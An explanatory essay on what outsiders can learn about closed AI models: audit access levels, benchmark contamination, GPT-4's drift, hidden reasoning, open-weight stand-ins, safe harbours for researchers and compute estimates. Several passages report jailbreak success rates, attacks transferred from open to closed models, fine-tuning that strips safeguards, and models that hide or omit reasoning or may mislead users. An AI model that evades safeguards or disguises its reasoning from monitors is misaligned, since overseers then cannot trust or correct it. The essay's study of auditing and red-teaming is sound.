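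Bostrom's paper is also relevant to the other side of the argument. By "openness" he mainly meant releasing source code and freely publishing algorithms and scientific ideas, and his warnings about a tighter race apply to those. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities and plans would help governments and the public prepare without requiring detailed technical information, though he thought it might also intensify the race. Training compute and loss do not fit neatly into these categories because they are technical facts, but before 2023 outsiders had used them mainly to judge how fast AI was advancing.

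Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find and fix safety problems, and the case for it has to outweigh that harm. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, an AI company, told The Verge that people need to know what assumptions a model's data has built into it before they can judge where it will fail. He compared the problem to a self-driving car that had never trained on snowy roads. William Falcon, who created a popular tool for training models, accepted OpenAI's commercial right to secrecy but asked how outside researchers were supposed to propose fixes. Bostrom gives a more general reason to involve outsiders, which is that developers get frequent objective feedback about whether their system is capable but much less about whether it is safe, so they can deceive themselves more easily about safety. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, which he said was why OpenAI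 gave some academic and research institutions access to them. With that access, researchers could test the finished system but not learn how OpenAI had made it.

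## What academics can and cannot establish about closed models

After GPT-4's release, most academics who studied the leading closed models had only black-box access to them. Such access lets researchers learn a lot about how a model behaves, but it is often not enough to explain the behaviour or to show that the model cannot do something dangerous.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out what auditors can do with each kind of access. The table gives the main points.

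| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to any input | Run test questions and search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible token | Use that information to guide the search |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity and the ability to train the model further | Calculate inputs that cause failures, study what the model represents internally, and bring out dormant abilities |
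| Outside-the-box | Methods, code, training data and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to its source, check the data, and choose tests that the developer missed |

Technical disclosure is a form of outside-the-box access, which white-box access does not include. For example, downloading a model's weights does not let someone search its training data.

Black-box tests can prove that a failure occurs, because one bad reply is enough, but they cannot prove that a model never fails. If an auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After 10,000 clean replies, that is 0.03%, which would mean up to 30,000 failures a week for a service answering 100 million weekly requests. This bound also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble real ones, and an attacker will look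 for unusual requests that cause failures.

White-box access allows stronger conclusions. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that may flatter its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only compare its replies to self-described liberals and conservatives. An auditor with access to the model's internal activity could check it for any trace of the user's politics. If the auditor finds none, the model is unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. Methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect, so this result would not be proof.

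*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that the results show how the system behaves in practice. Academics can also run the same tests on models from several companies, because the tests do not depend on how a model works inside. The two papers are compatible, since both accept that some questions need deeper access.

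Developers worry that giving outsiders deeper access could leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their methods on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model, or having them work on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. These arrangements could work for a few approved auditors but would not help most academics.

### Test questions in the training data

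Test questions that a model has memorised from its training data inflate its score. Let c be the share of questions it has memorised and T its accuracy on the rest. Its measured score S is then:

S = c + (1 − c)T

Outsiders cannot tell from a closed model's test score how much of it comes from memorised questions. A model that has memorised 30% of the questions and gets 71% of the others right scores about 80%, the same as a model that has memorised none and gets 80% right. The developer can search the training data for test questions, but outsiders cannot. They also cannot assume that overlap always inflates scores, because a model does not remember everything it has seen.

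Academics can partly avoid testing a model on questions from its training data by writing new questions or using very recent ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) used 50 programming problems whose earliest public solutions dated from December 2022. This works only if the developer collected the model's training data before the questions became public, and the questions soon become too old to test newer models.

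Another option is to keep the questions private. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Contamination, or training aimed at well-known tests, would produce this pattern, though the private benchmarks may also measure different skills. However, other researchers cannot check the quality of private questions.

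### Changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after release without explaining what it had changed. But it offered programmers dated snapshots, which Chen and colleagues used to compare the March and June 2023 versions. The table shows some of their results as percentages.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
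| Counts "happy numbers" in a range correctly | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Writes code that passes tests as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Same code after removal of extra text | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Same questions with a jailbreak | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

(A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of its squared digits. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

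The apparent decline in GPT-4's coding came from a change in formatting, although many people took the study as proof that the model was getting worse. By June, GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code, even though the prompt asked for code only, and the marks stopped the code from running. Without them, the June code was better than the March code. GPT-4 also improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on questions that required it to search Wikipedia and combine facts, largely because the March version had not followed the reply format that the software required.

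The result that attracted the most attention was about prime numbers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying them fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March model called almost all of them prime and the June model called almost all of them composite. Neither model was checking whether the numbers were prime, and the apparent drop in accuracy came from a change in which answer GPT-4 guessed.

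Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which gave the figures in the table. The March model still scored 84.0%. If it again got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, so it was not labelling every number prime. But Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with factors below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. Both sets of results would make sense if the March model correctly labelled the easy composites and labelled the rest prime.

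Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study showed a change in behaviour but gave no evidence of lost capability. Models acquire their capabilities mainly in pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat often, but developers can cheaply fine-tune their behaviour many times. Their interpretation is probably right, but outsiders had to infer it because OpenAI did not describe the updates. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison doubted that GPT-4 had become worse and thought the lack of release notes might matter more.

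Some updates have smaller effects. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some of them daily, and according to Chen and colleagues, most of the shifts it found on common benchmarks were below 5%. But individual answers can change even when the overall score changes little. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, yet 12.2% of its answers were different.

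For outside risk assessment, the jailbreak results matter more than the prime-number results. A well-known jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of sensitive questions in March and 31% in June. Anyone relying in the summer on a careful study from the spring would have thought the safeguards much weaker than they were. An update could just as easily weaken them without outsiders noticing.

### Results that nobody can repeat

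Narayanan and Kapoor could test the March model on composite numbers because OpenAI still offered it. They noted that the company kept snapshots for only a few months. After a developer retires a model, researchers can no longer test it and can study only the answers someone saved. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the replies, but those records could not have shown how the March model would treat composite numbers because their first test contained none.

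*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists continued access to an unchanging model among the things researchers often need. Technical disclosure would not be a substitute. Knowing GPT-4's parameter count and training data would help to explain an old result but not to reproduce it, because no university could afford to train the model again. For that, the developer would have to keep old versions running or release their weights. Published findings about training can be checked for longer, as Epoch AI's later correction of the Chinchilla formula shows.

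### Abilities that a test fails to draw out

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. The wording of a prompt can change the score a lot. In March 2023, GPT-4 counted happy numbers correctly 27.0% of the time when Chen and colleagues asked for just the answer, and 83.6% of the time when they asked it to work step by step. A tester who tried only the first prompt would have greatly underestimated the model's ability.

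Training models to refuse makes it harder for outsiders to find out what they can do. By June, GPT-4 directly answered only 5% of the sensitive questions but answered 31% with a jailbreak, so it could have answered many of the questions it refused. A better jailbreak might have raised the figure. Fine-tuning is a more thorough way to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safeguards. An auditor who can fine-tune a model learns more about what it might do if somebody stole it, or if its developer sold fine-tuning as a service.

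Details of the training data would help outsiders interpret a model's failures. If a developer disclosed that it had removed virology papers before pretraining, a model's failure on virology questions would be better evidence that the model lacked the knowledge. If the papers were in the data, the same failure would more likely result from a refusal or a badly worded question. Outsiders who know nothing about the data cannot choose between these explanations.

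The developer's own tests may not establish how risky a model is either. OpenAI published tests of whether its o1-preview model could help with biological weapons. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who could not tell from these multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and who doubted that OpenAI could tell.

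Disclosure cannot solve every problem in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor (October 2023) named three hard ones: results depend on the wording of the prompt, a test may not measure what it is supposed to, and the questions may be in the training data. A full account of the training data would largely solve the third problem but not the other two.

### Hidden reasoning

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, in which the model could try several approaches and correct its mistakes. On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% and GPT-4o averaged 12%. Users saw only a model-written summary of o1's reasoning.

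Visible reasoning had already proved useful to academics. Narayanan and Kapoor could see that the March version of GPT-4 listed the factors it needed to check to determine whether a number was prime, but didn't check them. If they had seen only the answer or a tidy summary of the method, they could easily have concluded that the model was doing the arithmetic. Reasoning text can also contain signs that a model has memorized a test question, suspects it is being tested, or is trying to mislead the user.

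*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model used on average between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per case, at least as much as it wrote in its visible answers, but the researchers could see only summaries of that reasoning. Under the three prompting methods they tried, the summaries were empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. They judged the summaries too unreliable to score, so they could assess only the final answers.

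Outsiders cannot even check how much reasoning a model has done. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) points out that hidden reasoning can make up more than 90% of the tokens a customer pays for. The paper proposes estimating the length of that reasoning from the question and answer. At best, the estimate would show whether a bill was plausible, and it would not reveal the content of the reasoning.

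OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation as reasons for hiding o1's reasoning from users. Monitoring works only if the model has no incentive to disguise its thoughts, so OpenAI did not want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

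The monitoring argument is mainly a reason not to train on a model's reasoning, and a company could show users the reasoning without training on it. But if users kept publishing embarrassing extracts, the company would be under pressure to train the model not to produce them, so hiding the reasoning may help keep it reliable for monitoring. Hiding it also means that only OpenAI, and anyone it gives access to, can do the monitoring.

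Anthropic at first showed users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explained that this would help users check answers and that the company's own researchers had used such text to look for deception. It also warned that attackers could study the reasoning to design better jailbreaks, and that models might learn to hide their thoughts if they knew people would read them. With Claude 4, Anthropic switched to showing summaries, saying this would prevent misuse.

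Access to models' reasoning has since narrowed further. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, no setting returns the raw reasoning text, a different model writes the summary of it, and recent models omit even the summary unless the user asks for it. Several models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning in the answer.

In 2026, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* emphasised another reason for withholding raw reasoning, which was to prevent distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Reasoning text is especially useful for distillation, and Anthropic argued that the resulting copies could gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards. This is a good reason not to show raw reasoning to everyone, since distillers may use thousands of fake accounts, but a weaker reason to refuse a university team that wants a few hundred transcripts and would sign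 an agreement not to train on them.

Google also replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. VentureBeat reported that a product manager called the change "purely cosmetic" and said it gave Gemini app users a cleaner experience. The change may be cosmetic for people who want only an answer, but programmers had been using the raw reasoning to find errors. In a thread titled *Massive Regression* on Google's developer forum, a member of the Gemini team said that raw reasoning might eventually become a critical requirement for all AI systems.

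Even the raw text of a model's reasoning would have given academics an incomplete picture. Anthropic warned in 2025 that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their reasoning, so a harmless-looking transcript is weak evidence of safety. A plan to deceive in the transcript would be much stronger evidence of danger, but a summary may omit it. Researchers also need the raw text to study how often the reasoning is misleading.

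### Open models as stand-ins

Academics who cannot examine a closed model can often study an open-weight one instead. They can keep a copy indefinitely, fine-tune it, read its reasoning, look at its internal activity and repeat each other's experiments. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI's o1, and Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* notes that R1 powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models also show their reasoning, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says that the company's hosted models will not do so for now.

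Open-weight developers also tend to publish more technical detail. DeepSeek's report on V3, the model underlying R1, gave 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only the active parameters count towards the compute formula, so:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about ten times the figure for GPT-3. The report on Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, gave 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both reports described the architecture and training method in detail but the data only in general terms. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, goes much further with its OLMo models, publishing the training data, the code and versions of the model saved during training. Academics can therefore search the data for test questions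 or see when an ability appeared.

Few developers are that open. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in a September 2026 report, and none came with the full data recipe that a common definition of open source requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. For most open models, then, academics have white-box access but little outside-the-box information. They can find out whether fine-tuning brings out a dangerous ability, but not whether the developer tried to keep material that teaches it out of the training data.

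The best open models are close to the best closed ones that the public can use. Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, measured the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a fixed index of tests. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the results. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a Claude model that was 64 days old when the Kimi weights came out. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other major open models were usually two to six months behind at release.

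Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that estimates based on public tests may be too low. All these comparisons leave out models that labs have trained but not released.

Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so researchers can use them to set a lower limit on what closed models can do. If an open model can help with a cyberattack, the best closed model probably has the underlying ability too, and may have had it for months. But an open model's failure is weak evidence that a stronger closed model would also fail, particularly if the ability appears suddenly as models improve.

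Attacks developed on open models often work on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. The researchers needed only black-box access to confirm that the attacks worked. Researchers also have good reason to expect findings about general mechanisms, such as how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards, to hold for other models, but they still have to test this.

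Exact failure rates are much less likely to transfer from open models to closed ones, because they depend on each company's data and post-training. An open model also cannot show how well a closed model's safeguards work, since these may include separate filters on the company's servers. Using open models to explain a closed model's behaviour is risky too. Researchers wrongly blamed RLHF for the behaviour of text-davinci-002, and results from an open model trained with RLHF would not have corrected them, because they were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained its model.

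Cost also limits the use of stand-ins. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 AI chips, and Mozilla described the model as open but said most people who have it cannot run it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A university group with one server is therefore studying a model further from the frontier than the headline lag suggests.

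Academics cannot count on a steady supply of open-weight models. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, the research firm RedMonk found that Meta had moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Moonshot had tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and developers were generally taking longer to release weights after announcing a model.

### Legal barriers and the safe-harbour proposal

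Even black-box testing can get a researcher's account suspended. Testing whether a model will produce dangerous or offensive material requires asking for it, which companies' terms of service usually forbid. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted images.

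Researchers also feared lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who exceed their authorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues gave no example of an AI company suing an academic under either law, but both had caused problems for security researchers. OpenAI had tried to have the New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its models amounted to hacking.

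These risks affected what researchers chose to study. According to conversations among Longpre and his colleagues, some picked less sensitive problems or shared their results only with close contacts. The conversations cannot show how common this was, and they did not include anyone the risks had deterred from safety research altogether. Much of the research focused on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, and Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account.

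Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, such as telling the company promptly and usually keeping the details confidential for 90 days. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, or companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

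Attackers could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argued that protection would depend on what people did, which they might have to justify in court, so someone who used a flaw to cause harm would not qualify. This test works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block someone who is asking how to make a weapon, often before it can know why they are asking. Approving researchers in advance would help, but a company could still avoid its harshest critics by choosing which institutions to trust.

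Several companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought it still unclear exactly which activities this covered.

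## How forecasters estimate what labs no longer report

Most frontier labs no longer publish their training compute, so forecasters estimate it from other available information. Epoch AI does much of this work and maintains a public database of over 3,700 models. Its *Please Report Your Compute* asked developers to publish the figure routinely. Without that figure, outsiders struggle to tell how much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms.

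### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate how much compute was used to train a model. Epoch AI prefers to count the training operations (C) from the published number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), usually with the formula C = 6ND, because this requires no guess about how efficiently the chips ran. This method works for DeepSeek-V3 but not for GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini Ultra, whose developers did not publish both numbers.

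The second method uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the manufacturer says a chip can perform, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Utilisation is the share of peak speed a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% utilisation for large language models. Its examples range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

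When outsiders know almost nothing about a training run, they can estimate its compute from the model's test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. To check the method, it leaves out some scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable.

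Small differences in benchmark scores can greatly change an estimate of training compute. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. If memorised questions add five points to a model's score, the estimate will be 2.6 times too high (10^(5/12) = 2.6). Better algorithms also inflate the estimate, so Epoch AI compared the leading models of 2024 only with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.

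Epoch AI also grades its estimates by how much it had to assume. The last column of the table shows how far off it thinks each estimate could be, with 90% confidence.

| What outsiders know | Grade | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute itself, or everything needed to calculate it | Confident | 3 times either way |
| Chips and training time, but not utilisation | Confident | 3 times either way |
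| Chips and training time, but not how precisely the chips stored numbers | Likely | 10 times either way |
| Only a credible range for chips and training time | Speculative | 31 times either way |

When forecasters use benchmark scores to estimate a model's undisclosed compute, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely that model resembles the ones they compare it with. As fewer labs publish compute figures, forecasters have fewer recent models to use for comparison.

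### Estimating GPT-4's compute from a leak

The best-known estimate of GPT-4's training compute depends on leaked figures. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format that labs usually choose for large models. Taking 95 days, which is 8.2 million seconds, and assuming utilisation of one-third:

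C = 25,000 × (8.2 × 10⁶) × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × ⅓ = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost 70 times as much compute as was used to train GPT-3. The number of chips and the training time come from the leak, the peak speed comes from Nvidia, and the utilisation is an assumption. The next table shows how changing one input at a time affects the estimate.

| Input changed | New value | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
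| Training time (leaked) | 90 days | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| | 100 days | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Number of chips (leaked) | 15,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| | 30,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation (assumed) | 25%, as for GPT-3 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| | 50% | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Peak speed | Half, for a more precise number format | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Combining the lowest values for time, chips and utilisation gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and combining the highest gives 4.0 × 10²⁵. If the leak is roughly right, the estimate is within a factor of about 2.5 of the true value. This is accurate enough to place GPT-4 on a graph that covers many orders of magnitude, but not to determine whether it exceeded a legal threshold such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act.

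The calculation cannot show whether the leak is right. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 entry as Speculative because the entry relies on secondhand reporting. Taken literally, that grade means the compute estimate could be off by a factor of 31 either way, which allows anything from about twice GPT-3's compute to 6.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is probably too wide for the compute figure alone, because Epoch AI gives each model a single grade based on the least certain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size.

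The scaling graph in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report shows compute relative to GPT-4, which is set to 1. With an estimate of GPT-4's compute, forecasters can also convert the graph's values to approximate FLOP. A model at 0.01 would have used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than GPT-3.

### How missing data weakens the trends

Forecasters need comparable figures for many models to estimate a trend, so gaps in the data are a bigger problem for trends than for single estimates. Epoch AI found that the time labs spend training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Only 38 models in its database met the conditions for inclusion, which included having an estimated training time and ranking among the top five by compute at release.

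Epoch AI used this trend to forecast when training runs would stop getting longer. Once a run would take more than about nine months, a lab would do better to start later with newer chips and algorithms. The central estimate was that frontier runs would reach this limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A more precise date would help forecasters because longer runs had contributed about a third of the growth in training compute.

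In another analysis, Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). These multiply to 3.6 times a year, but the direct estimate was 4.2. Over five years, the first rate compounds to growth of about 650 times and the second to about 1,260. Epoch AI attributed the difference to gaps in the data, because each of the three trends used a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product was 4.3. Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main analysis, partly because it had estimates for only 22 of the 63 models.

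Labs that publish their training details may differ systematically from labs that keep them secret, so a trend fitted to models from the open labs may not hold for models from the secretive ones.

Forecasts of the number of large models have similar problems. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) predicted about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI's database had 70 notable base models from 2023, but training compute for only 44. Epoch AI calculated that including the other models would change the forecast much less than changing its assumptions about investment would. For 2030, it projected 155 new notable models when extrapolating from all notable models, and 140 when extrapolating only from those with known compute.

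In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch AI's database to forecast that between 45 and 148 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would be released by the end of 2028. They warned that their central estimates were closer to lower bounds, because the database covers only notable models and so misses many smaller ones. They left out 2024 data, which were probably incomplete because Epoch AI often adds models several months after their release.

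Neither forecast can include models that labs keep secret. Epoch AI thought the public would usually know about the largest ones, but Claude 3.5 Opus was probably already an exception. Anthropic reportedly trained that model, the largest of its Claude 3.5 models, in 2024 but did not release it.

### The dispute over whether pretraining had stalled

Claude 3.5 Opus was one case in a larger dispute over whether bigger pretraining runs still produced much better models. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large runs. They also reported that a new version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations, that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, and that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

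Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had performed well. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic was using it to generate training data and judge answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SemiAnalysis also hinted that OpenAI was doing the same with Orion. This would make commercial sense because large models are expensive to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a lab that could transfer most of a large model's ability to a small one had little reason to sell the large one.

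Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thought both explanations could be true. He argued that if either lab had a dramatically better model, the lab would have sold it at a high price, as OpenAI already did with its $200-a-month subscription for the best version of o1. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on guesses about the labs' commercial decisions. Both explanations predicted that the labs would not release their largest models, which is what outsiders saw.

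OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 without disclosing its training compute, but outsiders had a few clues to its scale. *GPT 4.5* lists OpenAI's prices, which were 15 times those of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. It also quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, who said no single cluster of chips had enough compute for the run. Price is weak evidence of size, since a company can charge whatever it thinks customers will pay, but Tootoonchian's remark also points to a very large run.

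Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model, and regarded this as a disaster. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* defended the model by comparing it with Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, it performed at least as well as the Llama trend predicted. But OpenAI also had two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods. If those improvements helped, matching a trend based on compute alone is weaker evidence for scaling.

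Earlier generations of GPT each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Until late 2024, most labs used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made it possible to cut pretraining compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance.

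Epoch AI illustrated this with approximate costs. A lab could cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same performance. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and time while competitors were releasing strong models. Epoch AI's estimate covered only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

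Those who thought larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile expected labs to keep their models fairly small and use their extra compute elsewhere. Epoch AI predicted that the pause would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon roughly match pretraining compute, and labs would then have to increase the total to keep improving their models. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, also argued that labs would return to larger pretraining runs once reasoning methods reached the same diminishing returns.

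Josh You estimated that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the old pattern, would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. He therefore expected no new run of that size until 2027. Some people thought xAI might already have completed one, but other estimates of its largest run were closer to 10²⁶ FLOP.

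Epoch AI said its GPT-6 prediction could fail if labs ran short of good pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks. It was also becoming unclear what to count as a model's training compute. If a lab uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's total could arguably include the compute used to train the large one. Outsiders had no direct way to check most of these estimates until OpenAI published its pretraining record in November 2026.

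### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. If that is right, forecasters who ranked the models by training compute would have placed GPT-5 lower even if they had known the exact figure. Forecasters have come to rely more on measuring what models can do, which outsiders can test without knowing how a lab trained them.

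The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes an expert two hours.

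METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can and averages their successful times. It has the model attempt each task several times, then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (¼)^(1/β). For example, if β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

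METR can measure any public model as an ordinary customer, and the common scale lets it compare models released years apart. The 2025 paper found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

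The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months.

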